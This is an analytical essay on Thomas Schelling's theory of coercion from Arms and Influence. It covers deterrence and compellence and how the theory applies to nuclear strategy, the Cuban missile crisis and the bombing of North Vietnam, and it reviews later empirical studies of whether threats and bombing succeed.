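# Schelling's "diplomacy of violence": the power to hurt as bargaining power

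## What Schelling argued in 1966

The "diplomacy of violence" is bargaining that relies on the power to hurt. The phrase comes from *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling's book about how states use military power to influence one another. His central claim is that a state able to hurt another can get something in exchange for not doing so, and usually gets the most while the harm is still only a threat. The practice is ancient, and besieging generals, kidnappers and strikers have all used it. Schelling treated it as a subject of its own and tried to work out when it succeeds.

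Schelling came to the subject from government as much as from economics. Between 1948 and 1953 he worked for the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to postwar Europe, and then in the White House, according to *In Memoriam*, a notice by the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI). He taught at Yale, spent a year at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, and was a professor at Harvard from 1958 to 1990. The Nobel Prize's page *Thomas C. Schelling* records that he shared the 2005 economics prize for work that used game theory to explain conflict and cooperation. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses.

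*Arms and Influence* contains hardly any mathematics. Schelling argues with examples from traffic, parenting, sieges and Shakespeare. In the original preface, he remarked that diplomacy based on the power to hurt had no traditional name. "Military strategy" had usually meant the art of winning, and Americans had often left this diplomacy to the soldiers once a war was near. He said he had tried to discern a few of its underlying principles.

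### Brute force and the power to hurt

The opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, begins with what a country can do without bargaining if it is strong enough relative to its opponent. It can seize territory, expel an invader or disarm an enemy. Schelling calls this brute force, which means taking, holding or destroying something directly, whatever the opponent chooses to do.

Armies can also hurt people, which by itself gains and protects nothing. Apart from revenge or sport, the only use of hurting people is to make them change their behavior to avoid it. Schelling observed that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but hurting requires a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. Coercion means changing what someone chooses by threatening harm they can avoid by complying.

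The difference between brute force and coercion often lies in the purpose, not the weapon. One of Schelling's examples is the American war against the Comanches. Hunting them down to be rid of them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make the survivors change their conduct was coercion, or an attempt at it, even where the dead and the burned houses looked the same. Prison can likewise be meant to keep criminals off the street, which a full jail achieves, or to frighten people out of crime, which would ideally leave the jail empty.

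Brute force and the power to hurt also differ when both sides have them. Opposing armies offset each other because each one's strength is an obstacle to the other, and they cannot both win. The power to hurt is not offset in this way, since one country's loss of a city does nothing to spare the other country's cities. Both sides can therefore hold this power at the same time, and even a side with no hope of victory in the field can have it. Schelling pointed to the Jews in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British by force but could cause enough fear and frustration to eventually influence a decision. Retaliation does not reduce the harm a state can do, but the prospect of it affects whether the state is willing to carry out a threat and whether anyone believes it will.

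Schelling argued that, unlike brute force, which succeeds when it is used, the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve. Complying cannot undo harm already done, so a victim has reason to comply only if doing so can prevent future harm. Schelling called this threatened harm latent violence, meaning violence that the coercer can still inflict or withhold. He conceded that coercers often have to hurt someone first to show that they can and will, but even then the victim complies because they expect more harm if they refuse.

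Schelling's clearest historical case is Mexico City in 1847. He wrote that the Americans traded the captured capital for everything they wanted from the war, with a minimum of brutality. Elsewhere in the chapter he says the Mexicans gave up Texas, New Mexico and California. The Americans did not have to say what might happen to the city. Earlier in the war they had shelled the port of Veracruz, and when foreign consuls asked General Winfield Scott for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave, he refused and warned that his troops would fire on anyone who tried.

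Scott's army had to defeat Mexican forces before it could hold the capital hostage, and it is hard to say how much of the settlement came from fear for the city and how much from a war already lost. Schelling himself wrote that military victory had usually been "the price of admission" to this kind of bargaining, because a defending army stood between the attacker and the people he might hurt. In Europe, victory still had to come first through both world wars, but in his view nuclear weapons ended that requirement.

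Brute force is also more limited. It can drive people out or kill them, but it can accomplish only what needs no cooperation, and most of what states want from each other needs some. Schelling illustrated this with a technique of unarmed combat. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but then somebody has to carry him to jail. With a "come-along" hold, the policeman threatens pain and gives relief as long as the man walks, so he walks to jail himself. The relief matters as much as the pain, because a hold that hurt equally whether or not he walked would give him no reason to walk.

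Schelling explained at some length that his argument does not mean most violence is planned, perhaps because his way of writing invites that misreading. Violence is often wanton, he wrote, and even purposeful violence can get out of hand. The Crusaders who slaughtered the people of Jerusalem in 1099 were venting their rage after a long siege, not sending a message. Violence meant to coerce can also fail, as it did when French troops in Algeria eventually took up a war of pain themselves.

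The amount of destruction does not show whether coercion took place. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but Schelling argues that the threat of violence made the Danes submit. His thesis is therefore hard to test, because an observer has to know what people intended and feared. Schelling also chose his cases as illustrations, and a reader inclined to see bargaining in them will find it.

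### When a threat gives someone a reason to yield

A policeman's come-along hold meets most of the conditions Schelling thought coercion requires. The prisoner anticipates the pain, knows what the policeman wants, and can avoid the pain by complying. The policeman can safely assume that the prisoner values his arm. Between governments, any of these conditions can fail. A coercer has to find out what its adversary treasures and what scares it. It has to make clear what it is demanding and sometimes also what it is not. The target needs an assurance, stated or implied, that the harm will not come if it complies, because, as Schelling noted, the prospect of certain death may stun a man but gives him no choice.

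The two sides' interests must also overlap somewhat. If the coercer wanted the target's suffering above all, and the target hated the coercer's satisfaction above all, they would just go on hurting each other. They can bargain when the coercer wants what the target can do for it much more than it wants the target to suffer, and when complying would be less bad for the target than the harm.

A simple numerical example shows how these conditions fit together. The numbers are illustrative and not Schelling's own, but the approach is as old as his. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, set out threats as a table of payoffs in a March 1959 lecture. In the printed version, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish.

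Suppose that complying costs the target c = 10, in whatever unit it uses to weigh losses, and that the threatened harm is H = 100. The target expects the harm with probability p if it refuses and with probability q if it complies. Refusing then has an expected cost of pH. Complying costs c for certain, plus qH for the chance that the harm comes anyway. So the target yields when

c + qH < pH, which is the same as p − q > c/H.

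Here c/H is 0.1, so complying is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than ten percentage points. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, the target expects to lose 10 + 5 = 15 by complying and 30 by refusing, so it complies. If the threat stays the same but the target comes to suspect that harm may come even if it complies, q rises to 0.25. The target then expects to lose 10 + 25 = 35 by complying and 30 by refusing, so it refuses.

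A threat of greater harm can sometimes make up for a weak assurance. With p − q at only 0.05, any harm above 200 would again make yielding the target's better choice. But if q is at least as large as p, no amount of harm works, because complying does not make the target any safer.

In practice, p and q tend to rise together. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. Pauly calls this trade-off the "assurance dilemma" in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). If p in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while q rises from 0.05 to 0.45, the target expects to lose 55 by complying and 50 by refusing. It therefore refuses, even though it believes the threat more than before. Iraq in 2002 and 2003 may be a real case. Cebul and colleagues point out that Saddam Hussein had little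 reason to meet American demands if he thought Washington would try to remove him anyway.

The formula treats the target as one person adding up losses, and Schelling warned against taking that too literally. In his account, the German bombs that fell on London in 1940 were pure violence to the people underneath, but to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency, because frightened workers came late or stayed at home. A few casualties were not going to dictate his decisions. Coercing a government may mean shifting power inside it. Schelling thought that Hitler could not be coerced and that some of his generals could, but that they lacked the organization and skill to act.

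### Credibility

The arithmetic does not explain why p should be as high as 0.3. Credibility is how far the target believes that the coercer will carry out the threat if the target refuses. The target has an obvious reason to doubt this, because once it has refused, the threat has failed. By carrying it out, the coercer may lose money or lives or start a wider war, and may gain nothing. Schelling had set out this difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that the threat, not its fulfilment, achieves the aim, so a threatener needs some way to show beforehand that it would still have a reason to act after a refusal. Ellsberg spoke of the "built-in implausibility" of threats.

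Some threats are easy to believe. Schelling wrote at the start of *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the 1966 book, that no one doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. When a threat is hard to believe, the threatener can make it more credible by giving up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to stand and fight, and an attacker who sees this must plan for it. A government can publicly stake its reputation on acting, so that retreat would do it more harm than carrying out the threat. Schelling's earlier book also recommends splitting a large threat into small ones. A man who means to kick a dog should face a modest penalty for each step towards it, since small penalties are easier to believe in and he learns from the first few what to expect from the rest.

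Another way to make a threat believable is to seem a little mad. Schelling borrowed a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks freely about London with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the trigger. The police leave him alone because they believe he would use it. Schelling admired the logic but doubted that a government which has to appear responsible could keep up such an act for long. A state can instead start something it does not fully control. Nobody will believe a man in a rowing boat who says "row, or I'll drown us both", but if he begins to rock the boat, his companion faces a real danger, because the boat could capsize without either of them choosing it.

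### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling's best-known distinction, between deterrence and compellence as two uses of coercion, appears in the second chapter, from page 69, rather than in the opening one. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting an action, while compellence is a threat meant to make someone do something or stop what they are doing. Schelling settled on "compellence" as the best word he could find, because "coercion" covered both kinds of threat and "compulsion" had the wrong adjective.

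Schelling used two cars to show why it is harder to make someone act than to deter them. One driver has parked across the road, blocking the other. His threat is passive because he only has to stay there, and the other driver must decide whether to hit him. If the second driver threatens to collide unless the first one moves, the threat achieves little, since he can still choose to stop. He has to build up so much speed that he cannot stop, while the parked driver still has time to get out of the way. If starting a car takes longer than stopping one, this may be impossible.

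The deterrer sets the stage and waits, leaving the first move to the opponent, while the compeller has to move first. Deterrence can go on indefinitely, and ideally does, but compellence needs a deadline because otherwise, in Schelling's words, "tomorrow never comes". The deadline must leave the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to.

The threat also takes a different form. A deterrer can say what will happen if the opponent acts, but a compeller often has to apply the punishment until the opponent acts, because beginning an action is often the only way to become committed to it. A tripwire can set off a catastrophe far out of proportion to the thing it protects, because if the threat works the catastrophe never happens. But if someone holds up a large bomb and orders another person to move, the threat is not believable until he throws the bomb, which causes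 the damage he was threatening. Compellent pressure therefore has to be something the coercer can bear for as long as the target holds out.

Schelling liked slow methods, which put pressure on an opponent without a single violent act for them to answer. In June 1945, for example, French troops who had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and they left.

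Demands are usually clearer in deterrence than in attempts to make an opponent act. "Stop where you are" needs no explanation, while "go back" raises the question of how far. The small Western garrison in Berlin showed by its position what it would resist. Had the same troops advanced into East Berlin to make the Soviets give way, their movements would not have shown where they meant to stop.

Moving from deterrence to compellence weakens assurance most. "One more step and I shoot" works only with an unspoken promise not to shoot someone who stops. A deterrer demonstrates that promise every day that nothing happens. A compeller who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" asks the target to believe, without any evidence yet, that he won't demand a second mile. Schelling thought that only a long record of keeping such promises could do much to prove that he won't. In terms of the earlier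 arithmetic, q starts higher in compellence, and the coercer has fewer ways to lower it.

Schelling warned against pressing the distinction between deterrence and compellence too far. Making someone stop something they are already doing is much like compellence, even when the demand is phrased as "don't". Once two armies are fighting over a piece of ground, it may no longer matter much which side is deterring and which is compelling.

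Giving in to compellence is also more visible. A government that pulls its troops out after an ultimatum submits in public, whereas one that never invades its neighbour need not admit that it was deterred, and may not have been. The humiliation of submitting in public adds to c, the cost of complying. The coercer's own pressure can therefore make yielding harder, as Schelling said of the bombing of North Vietnam, then under way. He suggested that vague or private demands might sometimes help, since the target could meet them without appearing to. But the target may not understand a vague demand, and by Schelling's own account it cannot comply if it does not know what is wanted.

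## Nuclear strategy and the bombing of North Vietnam, 1961 to 1973

### What nuclear weapons changed

*The Diplomacy of Violence* disputes a claim often made in the 1950s and 1960s, that nuclear weapons had for the first time given man the means to destroy most of his own species. Schelling wrote that Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and that the United States could probably have killed everyone there with ordinary bombs, a blockade, an invasion and, if necessary, disease. He argued that an ice pick is enough to kill people who cannot resist. But the Americans had no reason to kill everyone in Japan, and he doubted that they would have persisted once wartime anger had faded.

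Nuclear weapons leave no time for the fury of war to pass. If a war can be over before the people in charge have slept, they have little chance to reflect or negotiate. Earlier wars had usually ended before the worst violence because one side surrendered. Schelling argued that in a nuclear war, any restraint would have to come during the fighting.

Bombers and missiles also removed the need to defeat an enemy's army before devastating its country. A government can now win every battle and still see its own cities destroyed. Schelling cautioned that two countries able to destroy each other may be like two gunfighters, each able to kill the other, where the faster one may survive. If a surprise attack could destroy the other side's weapons, neither side could count on its power to retaliate, and both would have a reason to attack first.

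Schelling read Hiroshima as coercion in nearly pure form. Destroying two industrial cities had little military value, and he wrote that the political target was "the survivors in Tokyo", who could still surrender and now had to expect more bombs. This describes latent violence well, but the evidence is as mixed as it is for Mexico City. Schelling thought that blockade and conventional bombing might have been enough against Japan by then, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two atomic bombings. In *The Art of Commitment* he added that the surrender owed as much to shifts of authority inside the Japanese government as to individuals changing their minds. The bombings fit his account, but nobody can show from this case how much the threat of further pain achieved by itself.

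### McNamara's proposal to spare cities

In a June 1962 speech at the University of Michigan, Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, described how restraint during a nuclear war might work. As far as feasible, the United States would aim at the enemy's forces rather than his cities, giving him the "strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities. McNamara said that armies had always approached conventional operations in much the same way.

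Schelling thought McNamara's proposal was sensible but the description of it was quite wrong. The Germans of the First World War had spared French civilians because they could not reach them without first breaking through the Allied lines, not because they hoped to get something in return. McNamara was proposing to leave alive millions of people whom American missiles could kill at any time, because the threat to kill them would be useful only while they were alive. Deterrence would then continue after the war had begun. Schelling called this a new approach to warfare.

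The "no cities" doctrine did not last long as declared policy. Shapley (1993), in her biography *Promise and Power*, writes that McNamara had been backing away from it almost since he announced it. The British and French governments were outraged because they saw it as an attempt to eliminate their independent nuclear forces. In the United States, according to *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), a note in Air & Space Forces Magazine, people feared that talk of limited war would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. McNamara turned to "assured destruction", although planning for less than all-out war continued. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that the United States must be able to absorb the full weight of an attack and still damage the attacker so badly that its society would no longer be viable.

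Assured destruction also depends on the power to hurt, but it uses the whole threat to prevent a war and reserves none of it for stopping one. Once war has started, an enemy who expects to lose his cities whatever he does has no reason to spare anyone else's. In the earlier arithmetic, q has risen to equal p. *Weakening the Belief in General War* (1967), one of the first reviews of *Arms and Influence*, pointed out this gap. Published in the journal *World Politics*, it called the book "a brilliant and important study" and contrasted it with McNamara's official position. The reviewer observed that McNamara wanted adversaries to believe that starting a general nuclear war would destroy them, when they might instead have faced a choice between capitulation and devastation.

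### How much officials took from Schelling

Schelling knew many of the policymakers. He ran crisis games for the Pentagon at Camp David between September 1961 and October 1963, according to Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy. Officials played for three days at a time, and the most senior to take part was Attorney General Robert Kennedy. In *Some Like it Cold*, a critical essay on Schelling's Cold War career, Sent (2006) lists Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, among the players. She adds that Schelling could not get a war started in these games, or get either side to consider nuclear weapons seriously.

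When Paul Nitze offered Schelling a job at the Pentagon as deputy for arms control, Schelling declined and recommended his close friend John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor he had known since they both worked on the Marshall Plan in Paris. Schelling promised to advise McNaughton, who became one of McNamara's closest aides on Vietnam.

This shows that Schelling had access, but it is weaker evidence that officials got their ideas from him. In a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara named Nitze and several other colleagues as his "tutors" in nuclear strategy. He did not name Schelling, though he ended the list by mentioning many others without naming them. A Pentagon paper, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, cites a McNamara statement from four months before the Michigan speech. It explains that controlled response depends on telling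 potential enemies as much as possible about American capabilities and intentions, so that they will also plan for restraint. Schelling would have agreed, but so would many others in Washington at the time.

Writers disagree more sharply about Schelling's influence on the Vietnam War. The journalist Fred Kaplan wrote in *Slate* in 2005 (excerpted by the History News Network) that President Johnson and McNamara "adopted Schelling's concept" early in 1964. A 2005 post on the political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money argued that a similar charge by another writer exaggerated Schelling's contribution to the war. The best witness is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on both the Cuban crisis and the escalation in Vietnam. In a paper for a private discussion group, *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) called a conscious application of Schelling's theory "highly unlikely". Maxwell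 Taylor and Walt Rostow, two influential advisers, had proposed coercing North Vietnam as early as 1961. Ellsberg thought that Schelling put into analytical form what people in his circles already assumed, and that officials could easily have invented the same tactics themselves.

Ellsberg was not neutral. Sent describes him as a former student of Schelling's, and *The Strategy of Conflict* had come out the year before Taylor and Rostow made their proposal. But he was not defending anyone. The same paper says the bombing was "a fair test of the theory" and that the theory did badly.

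### The Cuban missile crisis

Officials who planned the bombing had the Cuban missile crisis in mind as a recent success. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Its earlier warnings had failed to deter the Soviets from putting them there, so it now had to compel their removal. The demand was clear, and the Soviets were able to meet it. Kennedy put a naval blockade around the island. The blockade could not remove the missiles, but it left the Soviets to decide whether their ships would turn back. Schelling admired how this made a compellent threat work partly like a deterrent one, since the United States could hold its position and wait for the Soviets to act.

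On Saturday 27 October, Robert Kennedy set the deadline by telling the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer the next day. The assurance was an American promise not to invade Cuba if the missiles left. He also said privately that American missiles in Turkey would go soon afterwards, while denying that this was a trade. When Schelling wrote in 1966, the concession on Turkey was widely suspected but not confirmed, and Ellsberg notes that it stayed secret until Robert Kennedy's memoir came out in 1969. The case therefore supports Schelling less clearly than it first seemed to, because Khrushchev faced a threat but also got something in return, which made it easier to comply.

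According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), a chapter in the Cambridge history of the war, many airmen and political leaders concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that if the threat of bombing could make the Soviets retreat, it would surely work on a lesser country. Ellsberg at first doubted that Cuba had influenced anyone's thinking about Vietnam. He changed his mind when he read in Robert Kennedy's memoir that McNamara had argued for the blockade as a limited pressure that could be increased as needed. In late 1964, advisers made almost the same case for graduated bombing. In both crises the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large attack at the start and said that nothing less would work. They had been wrong about Cuba, and Ellsberg suspected that this made later warnings about Vietnam easier to ignore.

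### Rolling Thunder

Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to the autumn of 1968, was meant to make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. Inside the government, officials listed steps Hanoi might take, such as withdrawing the men it had sent south, stopping supplies, ending its radio traffic with the insurgents or publicly ordering them to lay down their arms. But according to Ellsberg, nobody gave Hanoi precise demands in 1964 or 1965, even in private. Officials disagreed about how much they wanted and doubted that any pressure would get it. Some did not want to commit to terms they might later have to compromise on.

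Air force commanders wanted a concentrated attack of sixteen to twenty-eight days on transport, power stations and industry. Johnson feared that this would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war, alarm America's allies and draw attention away from his social programmes. He chose a campaign that would begin in the south of North Vietnam and move north by stages, so that he could watch the reactions in Moscow and Beijing and adjust the pressure. McNaughton called this option "progressive squeeze-and-talk". *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, part of the Defense Department's own history in the Pentagon Papers, describes how reprisal raids turned step by step into sustained bombing of rising intensity.

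On 2 March 1965, 104 American and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a supply depot and a minor naval base (Parks 1982). The next raids came almost two weeks later. Taylor, by then ambassador in Saigon, feared that the North Vietnamese had seen the campaign as "a few isolated thunderclaps", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*. Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, said that the North Vietnamese probably had not known the planes were there.

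The planners relied on something close to Schelling's idea of a hostage. They expected Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader, to give up the war to save his country's industry as the bombs came closer to it. But *The Air Wars in Vietnam* counts only one steel mill, one cement factory and fewer than ten power plants in the whole country. With so little to threaten, Ellsberg pointed out, the Americans risked destroying their hostages before Hanoi had lost hope of winning in the South.

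The signals, like the demands, were unclear. In May 1965 Johnson stopped the bombing for five days. Cooper's *When Narratives Clash* repeats one official's recollection that Secretary of State Dean Rusk later compared the pause to a telephone call that Hanoi had not answered. The official added that Rusk never explained why the United States had not waited longer for an answer.

Rolling Thunder also attempted denial, by attacking the supplies that went south. A threat of punishment is meant to make an action too painful, while denial is meant to make it fail. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* gives figures that show why denial had little chance. Communist units in the South fought on average one day in thirty and needed only 34 tons of supplies a day from outside, mostly ammunition. North Vietnam was importing 5,700 tons a day and had the capacity to import 17,200. Defense Department analysts estimated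 in February 1967 that unrestricted bombing and mining the harbours would together cut that capacity to 7,200 tons, still more than the country was importing. Parks records that pilots and commanders complained bitterly about the limits civilians put on their targets, but on these figures lifting the limits would not have stopped the supplies.

American aircraft flew more than 350,000 combat sorties over the North, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the United States lost hundreds of airmen and planes. By American estimates, the bombing killed tens of thousands of North Vietnamese civilians. It did not have its intended effect on Hanoi, which sent more soldiers to the South and had 55,000 there by August 1967. Hanoi also refused to negotiate while the bombing continued. Talks opened in Paris in May 1968, after Johnson had stopped the bombing of most of the country, and he ended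 the campaign that autumn.

### McNaughton's question

The best-known story about Schelling and Vietnam concerns the planning of this campaign. McNaughton is said to have asked Schelling, an old friend, what kind of bombing would send Hanoi the right message. In Sent's version, Schelling thought the bombing should not last more than a few weeks, but he was "stumped", a word she quotes, and could not give a plausible answer to McNaughton's most basic questions.

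Both the phrase and the story are Kaplan's, from *The Wizards of Armageddon*, his 1983 history of the nuclear strategists. Kaplan retold the story in *Slate* in 2005 and Sent took it from the book, so their versions do not confirm each other. McNaughton died in a plane crash in 1967 and could not have given Kaplan his side. Sent is also inconsistent about whom Schelling advised on timing. She first names McNaughton, but in the next paragraph she says Schelling told McNamara that the bombing should get three weeks to produce results. Ellsberg was working in the Pentagon at the time, and his 1970 paper does not mention the conversation, though he had no particular need to.

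The two men were close and Schelling had promised his advice, so they quite likely talked about the bombing, but their exact words are much less certain. Even if Kaplan has every detail right, the story fits badly with his larger claim that Schelling supplied the strategy. In the story, Schelling has no answer to the basic questions and gives only one piece of advice, to limit the bombing to a few weeks, which the government ignored for more than three years.

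The United States first bombed North Vietnam in August 1964, after reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Schelling wrote admiringly that the raids were an "expressive bit of repartee". Sent reports that he testified for the administration in the Senate in 1968 and broke with the government only in 1970, when he and other Harvard scholars resigned as consultants over the invasion of Cambodia.

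### Whether Vietnam refuted him

The case against Schelling is that the United States, the strongest country in the world, inflicted graduated pain on North Vietnam, a small agricultural one, and threatened more, but it did not work. His defenders can answer that hardly any of his conditions for successful coercion were met. Hanoi did not know exactly what would satisfy Washington, had little assurance that the bombing would stop if it complied, and was being asked to abandon a struggle it considered vital.

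Schelling published some of this before anyone knew how the campaign would end. *The Art of Commitment* warns that one cannot usefully conduct "a six weeks' bombing campaign in North Vietnam" and stop it when the insurgents have been quiet for six months, because the bombing would be over long before anyone could tell whether Hanoi had complied. A coercer who wants lasting good behaviour has to get a pledge or a hostage, or be able to start again. Schelling also suspected that the American government did not know which kinds of North Vietnamese help mattered most, or how much control Hanoi had over the insurgents. If so, Washington was demanding a result, like a father who tells his son to get better grades, and the target of such a demand can try to comply and still fail.

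This answer could excuse any failure, because no real threat meets every condition. Schelling admitted that it was hard to find an important international event that came close to his ideal. His remarks on vague demands could also have explained a success. If Hanoi had quietly reduced its support in the summer of 1965, a reader could have cited them to show why the bombing had worked.

The theory can be tested only if somebody judges whether its conditions hold before the result is known. This was partly possible for Vietnam. Officials knew in 1964 that they had not agreed on their demands, and Ellsberg reports that intelligence analysts held out little hope for limited bombing. He described the problem using the "critical risk" from his work on blackmail, which is how sure a target must be that a threat is real before it will yield. Hanoi's critical risk was very high, and the risk it actually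 saw was low. In the earlier arithmetic, if Hanoi valued keeping the South in play at 90 and avoiding the threatened bombing at 100, complying would have to cut the chance of being bombed by more than 90 percentage points. If it valued the South at more than 100, no threat of that size could work. But nobody in Washington could know these values in advance, and estimating Hanoi's determination after the bombing had failed is a weak test of the theory.

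Ellsberg's deeper objection was that strategists wrote about conflict as a duel between two leaders and left out politics. This is a little unfair to Schelling, who insisted that coercing a government is different from coercing a person, but he did pay more attention to politics that helped a threat than to politics that undermined it. He cited the senators who thought Kennedy too restrained over Cuba, and whose anger may have persuaded Moscow that his patience had limits. In 1964 Johnson was campaigning against an opponent who favoured bombing, and promising voters that he would not send Americans to fight in Asia. Hanoi could see that he and much of the public were reluctant, and no choice of targets would have changed that.

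In practice, *Arms and Influence* was better at explaining why threats fail than at telling an official how to make one succeed. RAND's *Review of Arms and Influence* made a similar complaint at the time, arguing that Schelling had confined himself to persuasion with violence and so could not deal with "the most germane options". This was a serious limitation in Vietnam, where so much depended on who could hold the South.

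### The bombing of 1972

Many air commanders concluded instead that Johnson had bombed too gently, and argued that he would have won if he had bombed in 1965 as President Nixon did in 1972. North Vietnam invaded the South with regular divisions and tanks that spring, and Nixon responded with Operation Linebacker, which lasted from May to October. In December, with peace talks stalled, he sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days in Linebacker II. The two sides signed an agreement in Paris on 27 January 1973.

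*The Air Wars in Vietnam* rejects this because both the war and the aim had changed. An army with tanks needs far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas who fight one day in thirty, so bombing could now do real damage to Hanoi's campaign, which made it denial as much as punishment. Clodfelter's dissertation comparing the three campaigns, *Air Power and Limited War*, likewise found that their political effects differed greatly. Johnson had wanted a stable, independent, non-communist South Vietnam, while Nixon wanted the American prisoners back and a way out that let the South survive for a decent interval. The agreement also let Hanoi keep its troops in the South, so Hanoi had to concede much less than it would have under Johnson's terms.

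The effect of the December bombing is harder to judge. Hanoi had accepted most of the terms in October, but South Vietnam's president then refused them. The main evidence that the bombing worked is that Hanoi returned to the talks afterward. But the final text was close to the October draft, and Nixon also had reason to show Saigon that he would still use force on its behalf. The bombing also carried risks for the United States, and the New York Review of Books warned at the time that Nixon could undo months of progress towards détente and unite the world against America. At most, the eleven days of bombing got Hanoi to sign terms it had nearly accepted two months earlier, and its army took Saigon in April 1975.

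## What later research found about threats and punishment

### Bombing civilians and bombing armies

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape studied when bombing makes a government give in. He compared more than thirty campaigns, including those against Germany, Japan, Korea and Iraq, whereas people who argued about the bombing of North Vietnam usually compared only two. He counted a campaign as a success only if the target yielded while it could still have fought on, because a country that surrenders after its army has collapsed has been defeated rather than coerced.

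Pape separated four ways of using bombers. Punishment targets civilians, denial as he defined it targets the armed forces, and decapitation targets the leaders. The risk strategy, which he associated with Schelling, raises the punishment slowly and threatens worse to come. Pape concluded that denial can work and that punishment rarely does.

His explanation starts from a formula for the value of resisting:

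R = B·p(B) − C·p(C)

B is what the target hopes to win or keep by fighting on, and p(B) is its chance of succeeding. C is the cost of fighting on, and p(C) is the chance of having to pay it. The target should concede when R falls below zero. Punishment tries to raise C or p(C), while denial tries to lower p(B). Pape thought that conventional bombing could seldom raise the costs enough, because governments fighting over territory will accept heavy civilian losses and people under bombardment rarely rise against their rulers.

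The earlier arithmetic treated the loss from complying as fixed, but Pape's formula shows why it may vary. If Hanoi again valued the South at 90 and had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would lose 72 by giving up. If fighting had cut that chance to 20 per cent, it would lose only 18. If Hanoi also faced a threat of bombing that would do harm it valued at 100, and complying made the bombing 30 percentage points less likely, that reduction would be worth 30 to Hanoi. The same threat would therefore be too weak in the first case but strong enough in the second.

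Pape also rejected Schelling's reading of Hiroshima. He argued that Japan surrendered because its leaders saw that, after the blockade and the Soviet attack, they could no longer defend the home islands. The suffering in its cities, in his view, mattered much less. In a 2022 article for an Air Force journal, Pape still held that the critical use of airpower was against an enemy's forces in the field.

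According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, scholars soon complained that Pape's four categories were too mechanistic. Denial is also hard to distinguish from defeat. An Air University article that borrows Pape's title, *Bombing to Win*, points out that Germany did not surrender until the Red Army held Berlin, so years of attacks on its forces had not coerced it.

A more serious problem with using Pape against Schelling is that a bombing campaign usually begins after a threat has failed, so a study of campaigns leaves out the governments that gave in beforehand. In March 1939 the Czechoslovak president signed away his country's independence after Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and no bombing campaign followed. Pape's evidence is strong against the belief that more pain will eventually break a government that has decided to fight, but it is much weaker evidence about the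 effect of pain that is threatened and not yet inflicted.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested the question statistically, using every attempt they could find between 1917 and 1999 to coerce a state with air power. They defined coercion much as Schelling had. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), a blog post from the debate about bombing Syria, quotes their count of 19 successes and 34 failures in 53 cases. They agreed with Pape's main point, finding that success was more likely when the target's forces were vulnerable, while the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. They also found that demanding a change of leadership made success less likely, which fits Schelling's view that the target must find complying less bad than the harm.

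### Counting spoken threats

Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) examined threats in general rather than just bombing. Political scientists had written a great deal about deterrence but little about compellence, and the standard collections of international crises did not separate the two. Sechser collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit, but a show of troops could count as the threat.

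These rules exclude some famous cases, such as China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea. American troops had not yet crossed, so Sechser treated the warning as an attempt to preserve the status quo. He also left out threats made between countries already at war. He kept bluffs, and threats by governments that meant to attack anyway, because the target could not have known their intentions. The data include Robert Kennedy's message to the Soviet ambassador about Cuba.

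The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4 per cent. That figure excludes cases where the target complied only partly or where the state making the threat later took what it had demanded by force. The 1990 threat demanding that Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failure, although the American-led coalition then drove the Iraqi army out.

Sechser compared his figure with those from two studies of threats to defend an ally, which reported that deterrence worked in 59 and 50 per cent of cases. Compellence looks harder than deterrence, as Schelling said, but Sechser called the comparison tentative because states may make the two kinds of threat in quite different circumstances. The scholars also counted outcomes differently. Vesna Danilovic, whose work produced the 50 per cent figure, argued in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* that compromise should be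 a separate outcome between success and failure.

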